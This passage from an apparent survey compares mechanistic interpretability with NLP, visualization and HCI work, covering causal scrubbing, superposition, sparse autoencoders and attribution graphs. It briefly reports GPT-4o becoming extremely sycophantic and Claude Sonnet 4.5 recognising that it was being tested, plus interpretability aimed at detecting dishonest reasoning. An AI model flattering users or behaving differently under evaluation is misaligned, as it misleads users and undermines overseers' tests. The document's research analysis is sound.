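The two communities have since moved closer. In 2023 BlackboxNLP invited mechanistic researchers to join a panel on the meaning of their label. Long-standing NLP researchers began speaking at mechanistic interpretability meetings, and many adopted the label for their own work. Saphra and Wiegreffe point to the incentives: students were asking for the subject by name, and charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its money, had given millions of dollars in grants for it. The label is therefore weak evidence that NLP researchers have changed what they read, since the same paper could have appeared a few years earlier without it.

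Most of the contact took place at machine learning conferences. Nanda conceded at the BlackboxNLP panel that mechanistic researchers' new interest in peer review had not extended to specialised NLP venues. One serious obstacle for people used to publishing immediately was an ACL rule that restricted posting preprints around the time of submission. ACL has since dropped the rule.

The term "mechanistic interpretability" continued to broaden. A mechanistic interpretability workshop at ICML in 2026 accepted work on probes and other methods that don't identify a mechanism. Some researchers now call the original project of reverse-engineering a network "ambitious" mechanistic interpretability to distinguish it from this broader work.

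*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, January 2025), a joint review, is stronger evidence of convergence. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, led the project and contributed six of the 29 authors. Three were from Anthropic and two from Google DeepMind, and nine gave a university as their affiliation. The 29 included Mor Geva and Atticus Geiger, who had both published interpretability work at NLP venues, and Stephen Casper, whose interpretability work also appears at machine learning venues.

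The review by Sharkey and colleagues defines the label differently, dividing interpretability research by its aims. Some researchers build models that are understandable by design, others ask why a model made a particular decision, and mechanistic researchers ask how a model solves a whole class of problems. A bank that wants to explain one rejected loan application has the second aim, and a researcher who wants to know how the model weighs debts against income in general has the third. Because this definition depends on the question and not on who asks it, it includes much of the older NLP work.

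Sharkey and colleagues also accept some of the earlier criticism. They write that interpretability research has produced few tools that make the most advanced AI systems safer in practice, and that researchers have sometimes failed to compare their methods with simpler alternatives.

*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) gives a view from NLP. Potts, a linguist at Stanford University, wrote the essay for "Interpretability: the next 5years", an August 2025 meeting for academic and industry researchers. Anthropic and the interpretability company Goodfire organised the meeting. The essay predates it, so it is evidence of what one participant wanted to discuss, not of what the group concluded.

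Potts defends the field against most of its sceptics but finds it hard to answer the charge that it has not helped with AI safety. The main example is from 2025, when OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic. As far as the public knows, people noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, not from analysis of its internals, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the model's training and instructions. Potts would rely on behavioural testing for now and invest in interpretability for the long term, when such tests may start to fail.

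The essay ends by recommending deeper theory, analysis of things people care about, more improvements to actual models, and a move to "diversify away from AI safety". Potts mentions linguistics and cognitive science as fields that could benefit. The list does not include testing explanations on the people who would use them, which an HCI researcher would probably have added.

### The part played by HCI and visualization researchers

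Visualization researchers played a small part in this convergence, and HCI researchers played almost none. The people Saphra and Wiegreffe list for the 2024 ICML workshop on mechanistic interpretability came mainly from NLP, machine learning, physics and alignment. Saphra and Wiegreffe's evidence of growing unity concerns NLP, linguistics and cognitive science.

The reference list in the review by Sharkey and colleagues shows a similar pattern. The table covers its first 381 entries, which run alphabetically from A into T. Each entry counts towards the venue it lists, so a conference paper cited only as a preprint does not count towards the conference.

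| Venue named in the entry | Entries |
|---|---|
| VIS | 0 |
| CHI | 0 |
| FAccT | 4 |
| Distill | 9 |
| The Transformer Circuits website | 10 |
| LessWrong or the Alignment Forum | About 30 |
| Computational linguistics venues | About 40 |

About a tenth of the entries come from NLP venues, more than from the two forums. That is consistent with convergence, though several of the review's authors are NLP researchers. Less than 1% of the entries come from CHI, and 1% would be about four papers.

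The four FAccT papers are about the dangers of large language models, access for auditors, monitoring AI agents, and fairness in image models. Four of the review's authors co-wrote the one on access for auditors. None of the four is mainly a study of how people use explanations.

This is a single list, and it contains some works twice, including one of the Distill articles. Counting by venue also misses people who publish outside their original field. Martin Wattenberg, who co-wrote the review, is a well-known visualization researcher. The list includes two papers on the internals of language models that he wrote with two other visualization researchers, Fernanda Viégas and Hanspeter Pfister, and several colleagues. The papers appeared at ICLR and NeurIPS, so the count treats them as machine learning. Ideas from visualization could therefore reach mechanistic researchers through such people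 without any citation to VIS.

The review does contain a two-paragraph subsection on human-computer interaction. Sharkey and colleagues suggest that engineers, auditors and ordinary users could benefit from interactive tools for looking inside a model. For instance, a chatbot might have a dashboard that shows which internal features are influencing its answers and displays a warning when one is relevant to safety. Two of the four works they cite here have Wattenberg as an author, and a third is a Distill article.

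They also write, without a citation, that transparency helps users trust a system to the right degree. HCI researchers have treated this as an open question and tested it in user studies. This omission is a better example of a harmful gap than the zeros in the table. A paper on circuits has little need to cite CHI, but a proposal to show model internals to the public depends on how people respond to them.

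### Present aims

The leading company teams have not followed Potts's advice to move away from safety. Anthropic says its interpretability team increasingly applies its methods to real models, partly to make unsafe behaviour and dishonest reasoning easier to detect. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda describes a similar change in his team at Google DeepMind, which now chooses tasks that relate to safety problems in current models and on which it can measure progress. One influence on this decision was Anthropic's research on how its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised that it was being tested.

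Both teams have in effect taken some of Potts's other advice, since they now study problems that people outside the field care about. This change also gives them more reason to learn from HCI. For example, Anthropic has trained Claude to turn its internal activations into readable text, a method it calls natural language autoencoders. Circuit diagrams are mainly useful to specialists, but anyone who has to decide whether a model is safe can read a paragraph of plain English. They could also find that paragraph convincing when it is wrong about the model.

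## Methods and tests that were developed twice

Accusations of reinvention are easy to make and easy to deny, because any two papers about the internals of neural networks have something in common and no two are identical. A strict test of duplication has five conditions:

- The later work asks the same question as the earlier work.
- It answers the question with substantially the same method.
- The earlier work appeared first, where the later researchers could have found it.
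- The later researchers did not acknowledge it in their first publication or within about a year.
- The repetition had a cost that someone can name, such as wasted years or a mistake that others had already corrected.

Work that meets every condition except the last is a harmless duplicate. The one-year limit is a matter of judgment, and allows for researchers who discover a neighbouring literature soon after publishing, when few people have built on their work.

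### Swapping values inside a network

The two most similar methods come from a group at Stanford University and from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Both test a claim about how a network computes something by copying activations from one run of the network into another.

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) explain their version in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* with a network that adds three numbers x, y and z, each from 0 to 9. One hypothesis is that the network first adds x and y, stores the result at location L₁ and z at location L₂, and then adds the two. Correct answers can't confirm this, because a network that added y and z first would give the same totals.

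An interchange intervention can test what a network that adds three numbers stores at a location L₁. The researcher first runs the network on (1, 2, 3), which gives 6, and then on (4, 5, 6), recording the activation at L₁. The researcher then reruns (1, 2, 3) with the recorded activation in place of the one at L₁. If L₁ stores the sum of the first two numbers, it now holds 9, and the network should output 9 + 3 = 12. If L₁ stored the total of all three numbers and the network passed that on, the output would be 15. If the network did not use L₁, the output would still be 6.

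For any first input (x, y, z) and second input (x′, y′, z′), the prediction is:

output after the swap = x′ + y′ + z

The 1,000 possible inputs form a million ordered pairs. If the prediction holds for all of them, and a similar test succeeds for L₂, the two-step procedure is a "causal abstraction" of the network, a description that leaves out detail but correctly describes the causes. For larger networks, researchers test a sample of swaps and report the share that give the predicted output.

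Geiger and colleagues applied the method to two language models that judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The sentences contained many words like "every", "no" and "not", which made the task hard. A model based on BERT, an early transformer from Google, got 88% right, and an older type of network got 46%. The researchers searched both models for places that store intermediate results, such as the relation between the objects of the two sentences. They found part of the expected structure in the BERT model and none in the other.

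Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, a forum post from 2022, also starts from a claim about what each part of a network does, but its algorithm makes only swaps that should not change the answer. Suppose it tests the same claim about the adding network, starting from the input (1, 2, 3). L₁ should depend only on the sum of the first two numbers, so the algorithm can take L₁'s activation from any input where that sum is 3. L₂ should depend only on the last number.

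| | Interchange intervention | Causal scrubbing |
|---|---|---|
| Starting input | (1, 2, 3) | (1, 2, 3) |
| Where the value at L₁ comes from | Any other input, such as (4, 5, 6) | An input with x + y = 3, such as (0, 3, 8) |
| Where the value at L₂ comes from | The starting input | An input with z = 3, such as (9, 5, 3) |
| Predicted output | 12 | 6 |

The algorithm then works backwards towards the input. To compute the activation at L₁, it takes the 0 from a randomly chosen input that begins with 0, and the 3 from another that has 3 in the middle. L₁ is supposed to ignore z, so the algorithm takes z at random from a third input. If L₁ passes on information about z, the random value will make the answer wrong.

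The result is a score for the whole explanation. If L is the model's average error, the score is:

performance recovered = (L_shuffled − L_scrubbed) / (L_shuffled − L_normal)

L_normal is the error of the untouched model, L_scrubbed is the error after all the swaps, and L_shuffled is the error when the correct answers are shuffled randomly among the inputs. A perfect explanation scores 100%.

Redwood Research tried this on a small transformer that checks whether brackets in a sequence are balanced. The team tested three claims about how the model works. Two combinations of claims recovered 88% and 84% of performance, but all three together recovered only 72% because more specific claims allow more swaps. The final version mixed activations from up to 51 inputs in a single run.

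The team also tested the standard account of induction heads, which help a model continue repeated patterns. That account recovered only 35%. A revised account recovered 86% by allowing the heads to compare three consecutive words or word fragments instead of one, and information to travel by several extra routes. This was a new finding about a well-known mechanism, whether or not the method was new.

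### Whether causal scrubbing was a duplicate

Both methods test whether a proposed explanation matches the causes inside the network, and both use the same basic swap operation. The Stanford work appeared first. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* traces an early version to 2020.

However, the two methods can give different results for the same explanation. Suppose someone wrongly claims that L₁ and L₂ each store all three numbers, and that the output follows the copy at L₁ when the two copies differ. Causal scrubbing can then use only inputs with the same three numbers, so it changes nothing and the false claim passes. An interchange intervention catches the error. After the swap with (4, 5, 6), the output should be 15 if the claim is true, but the network outputs 12.

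Causal scrubbing is stricter in other situations. Early interchange interventions changed only one place in a network at a time. If a network calculates something in five places and takes a majority vote, changing one of them never alters the result, so the test can miss a wrong description of that place. Causal scrubbing changes all five and can expose the mistake. Later versions of the Stanford method also allow several changes at once, so the two methods are now more similar.

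Redwood's discussion of related work covers earlier uses of ablation and patching but not the Stanford papers. A reader pointed out the resemblance in the comments. One reply called causal scrubbing a quite different algorithm for a related problem. Another commenter listed the differences and judged that both methods implemented fundamentally the same idea, but later found the differences larger than they had first seemed. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023), published the following April by a group that included a member of the causal scrubbing team, did cite four papers by the Stanford researchers.

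The two methods now have a common theory. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) describes causal scrubbing in its own mathematical terms and notes that the method intervenes only on the network, never on the simple explanation. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) discusses both methods in its review of earlier work.

It is hard to say what harm this duplication did. One of the Redwood researchers later called causal scrubbing a solid intellectual contribution with little influence. The researcher said few people adopted it because it was awkward to implement and made their explanations look bad. The low scores helped persuade the team to give up interpretability research, a decision the researcher was glad of. The researcher also admitted to not knowing what a score of 20% or 50% meant. Reading the Stanford papers might have helped with that question,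 but there is no evidence that it would have. When asked, in effect, whether a simpler method would have been enough, the researcher guessed not, because it would not have given one score for the whole explanation.

The clearest harm is confusion over names. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) lists "causal tracing" and "interchange intervention" as other names for activation patching. But Redwood Research uses "causal tracing" for a different experiment, which first corrupts activations with random noise. Geiger and colleagues (2025) found that some authors also use "activation patching" for ablation or steering. A reader comparing two patching results may therefore have to work out what each team did. Causal scrubbing is one of many sources of this confusion.

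Causal scrubbing closely paralleled the Stanford work but did not duplicate it, and credit came late. The neglect of both methods was probably a bigger problem than their overlap. Redwood complained in 2022 that researchers generally judged explanations by ad hoc methods. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* made nearly the same complaint in 2024, when both methods were available to anyone.

### Neurons with several meanings

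The alignment community calls a neuron "polysemantic" if it responds to several unrelated things. Olah and colleagues described such neurons in image models in 2017 and called them polysemantic in 2020. The community's main explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting the features overlap.

Imagine two neurons that have to represent three features, A, B and C. The activations of two neurons are a point on a flat surface, so each feature can be an arrow of length 1 from the centre, with 120 degrees between any two arrows. To read off a feature, the network measures how far the point lies along its arrow and treats negative values as zero:

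| Active features | Reading for A | Reading for B | Reading for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| A and B | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The network recovers a single active feature perfectly. When two are active, it recovers the right ones at half strength, and when three are active, the arrows cancel out and it recovers none. The scheme therefore works only if features are sparse, meaning that few are active at the same time. It also makes both neurons polysemantic, because each helps to represent at least two features.

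The 2025 review by Sharkey and colleagues credits a 1981 paper by Geoffrey Hinton with the idea that what a network represents need not match its individual neurons. The review also cites studies from 2015 and 2016 that found artificial neurons with several meanings, and neuroscientists who reported similar cells in brains from 2007 on. In 1989 Simon Thorpe discussed "distributed coding", which can represent more concepts than there are units.

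The closest precursor comes from work on word embeddings, which give "bank" a single vector although the word can mean a lender or the side of a river. In 2016 Sanjeev Arora and colleagues called such words "polysemous" and described their vectors as a superposition of the different senses. The alignment community began using almost the same vocabulary four years later.

Researchers in another literature, which goes back at least to work by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues in 2012, call the problem "entanglement". They aim for a disentangled representation, in which each coordinate tracks one independent property of the data. For pictures of chairs, one coordinate might give the chair's size and another the camera angle. The alignment community's best-known internal critic argued that "polysemanticity" and "superposition" were largely new names for entanglement.

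Superposition is a theory about one particular cause of entanglement, which is that a network represents more features than it has neurons. Entanglement can also occur without it. Suppose two neurons represent two features along directions at right angles to each other but diagonal to the neurons' axes. Both neurons respond to both features, so they are entangled and polysemantic, but rotating the coordinates by 45 degrees gives each feature its own axis. With three features, no rotation can do this, because there are only two axes. Superposition therefore suggests a different remedy, which is to search for more directions than there are neurons.

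The aims also differed, since disentanglement researchers usually trained new models to keep properties apart, while Olah and colleagues wanted to understand existing models. This difference matters less than the mathematical one, because a disentangled model can be part of a larger system that someone wants to explain.

The observation that a single neuron can represent several meanings meets the first four conditions of the test. The 2017 and 2020 articles barely discuss the older literature, and only a 2022 paper on superposition covers it properly. The theory of superposition in neural networks does not meet the condition on method, although Arora's group deserves credit for an early version of the theory.

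One researcher reported being confused and limited by the fields' different terms. The separation between fields also showed when alignment researchers tried to build models with fewer polysemantic neurons. In 2022 an Anthropic team designed a component that makes neurons in the same layer compete, so that fewer are active together. A critic complained that the team wrote little about older designs based on competition, including one in AlexNet, the image classifier that made deep learning popular in 2012.

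Knowing those designs might not have changed the result. Sharkey and colleagues write that many attempts to train more interpretable activations have made models less capable without removing all superposition. The same observation was made twice, which did little harm, and the theory that followed was partly new.

### The ancestry of sparse autoencoders

If features overlap, researchers need a way to separate them. The alignment community now usually uses the sparse autoencoder, which belongs to a family of methods called sparse dictionary learning. These methods try to write each vector as a combination of a few entries from a long dictionary, and they usually minimise the same quantity as a basic sparse autoencoder.

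The methods differ in how they find the feature strengths f. In classical sparse coding, a program searches for the best f separately for every x. A sparse autoencoder uses one small trained layer to calculate f in a single step. This is much faster for billions of vectors, but the resulting f may be worse than the one a full search would find.

Bruno Olshausen and David Field made sparse coding famous in 1996, when they applied it to small patches of photographs. The dictionary entries came to resemble the edges that cells in the visual cortex respond to. Arora and colleagues later used sparse coding to separate the different senses of a word. NLP researchers have also long been interested in sparse representations, and Saphra and Wiegreffe list seven papers on them from 2018 to 2023.

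Zeyu Yun, Yubei Chen, Olshausen and Yann LeCun applied the method to transformers in 2021, in *Transformer Visualization via Dictionary Learning*. They learned a dictionary from BERT's activations, which they describe in the subtitle as a "linear superposition" of factors. The factors ranged from particular senses of a word to patterns that cover whole sentences. Yun and colleagues used the same dictionary for every layer, so they could see in which layers each factor was most active.

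The question and much of the method were therefore in print two years before sparse autoencoders became popular in 2023. That year, Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues published one of the first papers to use sparse autoencoders on language models. They named Yun and colleagues as one of the few earlier teams to learn such dictionaries from trained models, which rules out duplication.

Later accounts shorten this history. When Sharkey and colleagues explain why the community turned to sparse dictionary learning, the earliest work they cite is a 2021 report from Anthropic. They cite Yun and colleagues in the same discussion, but only as evidence that a feature can span several layers. A newcomer relying on this account would not learn that Yun and colleagues had already applied dictionary learning to a transformer in 2021.

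The newer work was larger in scale. OpenAI researchers, for example, trained a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4. Superposition also gave a reason to expect more features than neurons, whereas earlier researchers had mostly found only that long dictionaries worked well. Related tools followed, such as transcoders, which predict the next layer's activations instead of rebuilding the current ones. Researchers use such tools to draw attribution graphs, which trace how features influence one another.

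The method still had weaknesses at larger scale. A standard check is to put the rebuilt activations back into the model and measure how much its performance drops. With the 16-million-feature autoencoder in place, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of its computing power. In another study that Sharkey and colleagues cite, similar replacements cut the performance of GPT-2 small by 10% when the autoencoder was trained on text for the task, and by 40% when it was trained on general text.

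A longer dictionary reduces these errors, but a dictionary with one entry for every example would reconstruct the examples without explaining them. The features also depend on the training text. An autoencoder trained on chat conversations has a good feature for refusing a harmful request, while one trained on ordinary web text may not.

It is easier to argue that repetition was harmful in how researchers check sparse autoencoder features. Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that old objections to probes also apply to sparse autoencoders, including the lack of evidence that the model uses the information they find. NLP researchers had responded to those objections in papers from 2018 and 2021 by intervening on the information their probes found. Proposals in 2024 to test sparse autoencoder features by intervention repeated that idea.

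Sparse autoencoders are therefore an acknowledged extension of older work. But their users had to relearn a lesson about evidence, and they may have confidently labeled features that do nothing. No one seems to have counted how many published labels describe such features.

### Tests on random networks

A good way to check an explanation method is to apply it to an untrained network. If the explanations look just as good as those for a trained network, they can't contain much information about what the network learned in training.

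In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced the learned weights of trained image classifiers with random ones, layer by layer, starting nearest the output. After each step they recalculated the saliency maps and measured their similarity to the originals. They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels, so that the networks could only memorise the answers.

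Maps from plain gradients and from Grad-CAM changed as the weights became random, as they should. Maps from guided backpropagation, a popular method that produces sharp outlines, barely changed when the higher layers were random. Those outlines came largely from the image and the network's structure, so they could not explain the decision the network had learned to make.

NLP researchers ran into a similar problem with probes. As Saphra and Wiegreffe recount, many early probes appeared to extract more information from random embeddings than from trained ones. A powerful probe can learn the task itself, whatever it receives as input. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a remedy in 2019. They gave each word an arbitrary label and trained a second probe to predict it:

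selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the arbitrary task

If a probe identifies nouns and verbs with 95% accuracy but also predicts arbitrary labels with 90% accuracy, its selectivity is 5 percentage points. Most of its success may come from memorising words.

In 2025, Thomas Heap and colleagues published *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. They trained sparse autoencoders on language models from the Pythia family, with up to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. They scored the features with a common automatic procedure in which language models describe a feature from the texts that activate it, then use the description to predict which other texts will activate it. Random and trained transformers received similar scores.

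A sparse autoencoder can find features in a random network because the network's activations still depend on the words in the text. A feature that responds to "bank" can be real and easy to describe even if the network has learned nothing about banks. A high interpretability score is therefore poor evidence that a feature reflects something the model learned, though the result doesn't prove that features of trained models are meaningless.

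Anthropic had tried a smaller version of this control in 2023. Its researchers trained an autoencoder on a one-layer model with random weights and found many features that responded to a single word or word fragment. They concluded that training had given their trained model a richer structure than the text alone could explain. This is compatible with the 2025 result, because simple single-word features can score highly without reflecting that richer structure.

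The sparse autoencoder tests borrow the logic of the 2018 test but apply it to a different method and produce a new result, so they would not be duplicates even if their papers had cited none of the earlier work. The earlier results could not have made them unnecessary, because the failure of guided backpropagation does not show whether a sparse autoencoder will fail.

In this case, researchers repeated earlier work too little. The 2018 paper was one of the criticisms of saliency maps that preceded the term "mechanistic interpretability". The mechanistic interpretability community took its name partly from those doubts, so it had good reason to run the same controls on its own tools. Sparse autoencoders attracted much follow-up work after 2023, and anyone who relied on automatic scores during the next two years may have overestimated what the scores showed.

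Circuits need a similar control. In 2020 Vivek Ramanujan and colleagues showed that removing some weights from a random network, without changing the rest, can leave a smaller network that performs a task well. So if researchers strip a trained model down to a part that still does arithmetic, that alone doesn't prove that the full model uses this part for arithmetic, because selecting the part may have created the ability.

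### When repetition helps

One researcher who defended reinvention wanted critics to show exactly which claim of novelty was false and where the earlier result had appeared. The demand is fair, and the renaming of entangled neurons is the example that comes closest to meeting it.

Independent rediscovery can confirm a result. Neuroscientists and AI researchers used very different methods to find cells and artificial neurons that each represent several things, which makes it unlikely that either group was misled by its tools. In 2023, Anthropic and Cunningham's team reported interpretable features from sparse autoencoders at about the same time. Their agreement is weaker confirmation because they used nearly the same method and could have made the same mistake.

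Neither interchange interventions nor causal scrubbing can separate two variables that always change together in the data. If the loan applicants with missed payments are exactly those with low incomes, neither method can show which of the two a location in the network stores, because every swap changes both. If both methods supported the claim that it stores missed payments, the second result would add little to the first. Readers can judge this only if they know that the methods are related, which is a practical reason to cite a parallel method even if nobody copied it.

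New terms are useful when they mark a real difference. "Superposition", for example, separates the case that a rotation can solve from the one it can't. "Activation patching" has become less useful as its meaning has broadened. Geiger and colleagues (2025) propose keeping it as a broad term for any intervention on a network's hidden activations, and using "interchange intervention" only for swapping in a value from another input.

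The precursors in these four cases all come from machine learning, NLP, neuroscience or the theory of causality, and none from VIS or CHI. This is partly because the complaints came from NLP and machine learning researchers, who are best placed to recognise their own methods in someone else's paper. It also fits the kind of work involved, since alignment researchers who need a way to split up activations have little reason to reinvent a user study. If they have neglected HCI and visualization, the evidence is more likely to be in the interfaces they build and in their untested claims about human understanding.

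## Visualization systems for inspecting neural networks

Visualization researchers built interactive tools for inspecting neural networks well before Anthropic released its own for language models. Some of the older tools resemble Anthropic's, and even the main diagram has the same name. But most of the evidence that they work comes from a few examples chosen by their makers.

### Papers about models at VIS

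In *Visualization of Machine Learning Models through Their Spatial and Temporal Listeners*, Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) collected VIS conference papers that show how models behave. They started with 1,052 papers from 2010 to 2024. The papers from before 2021 came from VAST, the visual analytics part of VIS, and the later ones came from all of VIS because VAST had merged into the main conference. They filtered the papers by keyword, screened the rest with two language models, and kept the 136 that both models accepted. They found relevant figures in 128 of these papers and classified 331 figures in all, partly by hand and partly with a language model.

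The selection seems reliable, since 31 of the 33 papers that both language models accepted in a test were correctly chosen. The labels for individual figures are less accurate, scoring between 0.74 and 0.85 against human labels on a scale where 1 is perfect.

The number of papers rose sharply around 2017 and then stayed between 11 and 16 a year. Most show what a model produces rather than how it works. Model outputs appear in 94% of the papers, and the figures were usually meant mainly to evaluate performance. Figures that show a network's structure or its activations became more common after 2017, but Wu and colleagues report a decline in recent years. This decline at VIS is uncertain because one paper changes the annual share by six to nine percentage points. At the ML venues, meanwhile, the share of explainability papers on mechanistic interpretability was growing.

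Papers on inner workings attracted more citations than their number would suggest. To compare papers of different ages, Wu and colleagues gave each one a weight:

w = citations / (2026 − year + 1)

A 2018 paper with 180 citations gets a weight of 20, and a 2024 paper with 30 citations gets 10. This weighting doesn't entirely remove the effect of age, because new papers often need a few years to become known. Papers on inner workings were most common in the middle of the period, so some of their advantage may be due to timing.

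Two of the early tools, LSTMVis and Seq2Seq-Vis, were for language. LSTMVis was built for LSTMs, networks that read text one word at a time and were widely used before the transformer. *Are We Closing the Loop Yet?* (Subramonyam and Hullman, 2023), a survey of visualization tools for machine learning, describes some of the choices behind both tools. The makers of LSTMVis expected users to know the internal structure of their networks well. They decided against projections, which flatten data with many dimensions into a two-dimensional map, because users found the results harder to interpret when the tool lost its connection to the data. Seq2Seq-Vis was for translation, and its example was a German–English model. Its makers acknowledged that it was difficult to say exactly what had led the model to a decision.

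### Summit's graphs of image classes

In *Summit*, Hohman, Park and colleagues (2019) introduced a diagram they called an "attribution graph". It summarises how an image classifier recognises a whole class of pictures, such as tench, a kind of fish. They used the classifier InceptionV1 and 1.2 million images in 1,000 classes. Each layer of InceptionV1 has many channels, which are detectors that the network applies at every position in an image, for example to find fur or the edge of an object.

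Summit first finds the channels that matter for a class. For each image in the class, it records every channel's strongest activation anywhere in the image. It then lists each layer's most active channels in descending order until their activations add up to 3% of the layer's total. A channel's importance is the number of images for which it is listed.

Next, Summit measures how much each channel i contributes to each channel j in the following layer:

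L_ij = max(X_i ∗ K_ij)

X_i is the grid of channel i's activations across the image, K_ij is the learned filter that connects channel i to channel j, and ∗ means sliding the filter over the grid. This produces a new grid of contributions, and Summit keeps the largest value. For every image and every channel j, it lists the five channels i with the largest contributions. If a "scales" channel is on the list for a "hands holding fish" channel in 700 tench images, the edge between them has a weight of 700.

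The full graph has a few thousand nodes and a few hundred thousand edges, too many to read. Summit reduces it with Personalized PageRank, a variant of Google's method for ranking web pages. A channel scores highly if it is important for the class or if other high-scoring channels link to it. Summit keeps the highest-scoring channels in each layer, up to a combined 7.5% of the layer's total score. It draws each node as a synthetic image that strongly activates that channel, and the user can call up ten real image patches that do the same.

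The tench graph contained detectors for fingers, hands and people, but none for a fish's eye, face or fins. Hohman and colleagues looked at the training images and found that most showed a person holding the fish. They then examined the graph for the lionfish, whose venomous spines people avoid touching, and found no detectors for people.

The tench example convincingly shows a tool helping its users find a fact about the data. It is weaker evidence about the network, because Hohman and colleagues did not switch off the "hands" channels to see whether the classifier still recognised a tench. Their evidence consists of examples like this one, which they explored themselves. They had shown Summit to researchers in industry and government laboratories, but were still planning long-term studies with them.

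### Anthropic's graphs of single predictions

Anthropic's researchers use attribution graphs to explain why a language model produced a particular word or word fragment. A transformer alternates between attention layers and MLPs, which are layers that process the information at each position in the text. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) first replace the MLPs with a "cross-layer transcoder" trained to imitate them using sparse features. Each feature takes input from the model's activity at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features.

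For a smaller research model with 18 layers, the best replacement predicted the same next word fragment as the original on only 50% of the test prompts. The test left out the easiest cases, using only prompts that the original completed correctly but without great confidence. To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore add the replacement's errors back in as fixed quantities and copy the attention patterns from the original. The corrected version gives exactly the original's output on that prompt, but it may compute it differently.

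The nodes of the graph are the active features, the word fragments of the prompt, the errors and the possible outputs. An edge from a source feature s to a target t has the weight:

A_st = a_s × w_st

Here a_s is how active the source feature is, and w_st is the strength of its connection to the target. The edges into a feature add up to its total input. If a "Digital" feature has an activation of 4 and a connection of 0.5 to a "say D" feature, the edge contributes 2. A second edge contributing −0.5 would reduce the total to 1.5.

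One example is the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG". The graph shows three main paths, from the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote their first letters. To test these paths, the researchers reversed the activations of each word's features, and the features for the matching letter weakened.

Part of that test is almost certain to succeed because attention is frozen in these experiments, so the direct effect of one feature on the next nearly always agrees with the graph. Agreement on later effects is more informative. On 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between one feature's influence on another in the graph and the measured effect of switching off the first. The graph's predictions were reasonably good a few layers further on and much worse over longer distances.

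Frozen attention also leaves out important mechanisms, such as induction heads. When the model completes a second "Aunt" with "Sally", the graph traces the prediction to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show why the model attended to it. Ameisen and colleagues write that in many cases this limitation makes their graphs "essentially useless". Four months later, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) added explanations of attention patterns to the graphs.

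### Similarities and differences

| | Summit | Circuit tracing |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of one graph | A class of images | One output for one prompt |
| Main type of node | A channel of the network | An active feature of the replacement model at one position in the text |
| Weight of an edge | Number of images in which the source was among the five largest contributors to the target | Amount that the source adds to the target's input, or takes away |
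| Way of choosing nodes | Personalized PageRank | Total influence on the output |
| Main evidence | Examples explored by the makers | Case studies by the makers, with interventions on the model |

Edges in Summit differ from those in circuit tracing. Summit gives the largest and fifth-largest contributors equal weight and ignores influences that reduce a channel's activation. In circuit tracing, negative edges can be an important part of the explanation. For example, when Anthropic's research model completes a sentence about Michael Jordan's sport, features related to basketball promote "basketball" and suppress "football".

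The ways of choosing nodes are more alike. Ameisen and colleagues make all edge weights positive and scale them so that the edges into each node add up to 1. They put these numbers in a matrix A and calculate:

B = A + A² + A³ + …

The first term covers direct influence, the second covers paths of two steps, and so on. If one feature supplies 50% of a second feature's input, and the second supplies 40% of the input to the output, the path through both adds 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 to the first feature's influence on the output. PageRank also adds up paths of every length, but it gives longer ones less weight. With its usual settings, Anthropic's method removes about 90% of the nodes and keeps about 80% of the influence on the output.

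Circuit tracing answers a different question from Summit with largely different methods, so it does not duplicate Summit. Ameisen and colleagues name two papers as the most similar earlier work, one by Dunefsky and colleagues and one by Ge and colleagues, which also used transcoders to make graphs for single prompts. Their discussion of related work doesn't mention Summit by name, but it cites many works without naming them, so Summit may still be in the references. Both projects use the term "attribution", but it was already a common word for measuring what contributes to an output, so the shared term doesn't show that anyone copied it.

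The evidence that ideas moved the other way is clearer. Hohman and colleagues drew on several articles from Distill, including one on "activation atlases" that Shan Carter and Chris Olah co-wrote with others. Carter and Olah later worked on *Circuit Tracing*. Martin Wattenberg, the visualization researcher who co-wrote the 2025 review of open problems, commented on a draft of *Circuit Tracing*. The two lines of work therefore had people in common, regardless of which papers they cite.

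### Methods beyond drawing

Summit's main strength was that it summarised thousands of inputs at once. Anthropic's researchers want to do this too, because a graph for one prompt may not apply to the next. The obvious approach is to use the fixed connection weights between features, which are the same for every prompt. But among millions of features, many pairs have strong connections that never matter because the two are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues therefore adjust the weight V_st between a source s and a target t:

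V′_st = V_st × mean(a_s a_t) / mean(a_t)

The means are calculated over a large body of text. If two features are never active together, the adjusted weight between them is zero. For a feature that promotes the names of games, this adjustment removed many connections that made no sense. It also hides some real connections, because a feature that always suppresses another is never active at the same time as it.

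Visualization researchers have also studied how to compare graphs. Hohman and colleagues looked at the overlap between the graphs for black bears and brown bears, and found that the two classes shared general bear detectors but separated in later layers by the colour of the fur and face. Looking for overlap in this way would often fail on Anthropic's graphs. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and found no feature active on all of them. The overlap of the twelve graphs would therefore contain no "say during" node, even though every graph ends in that word.

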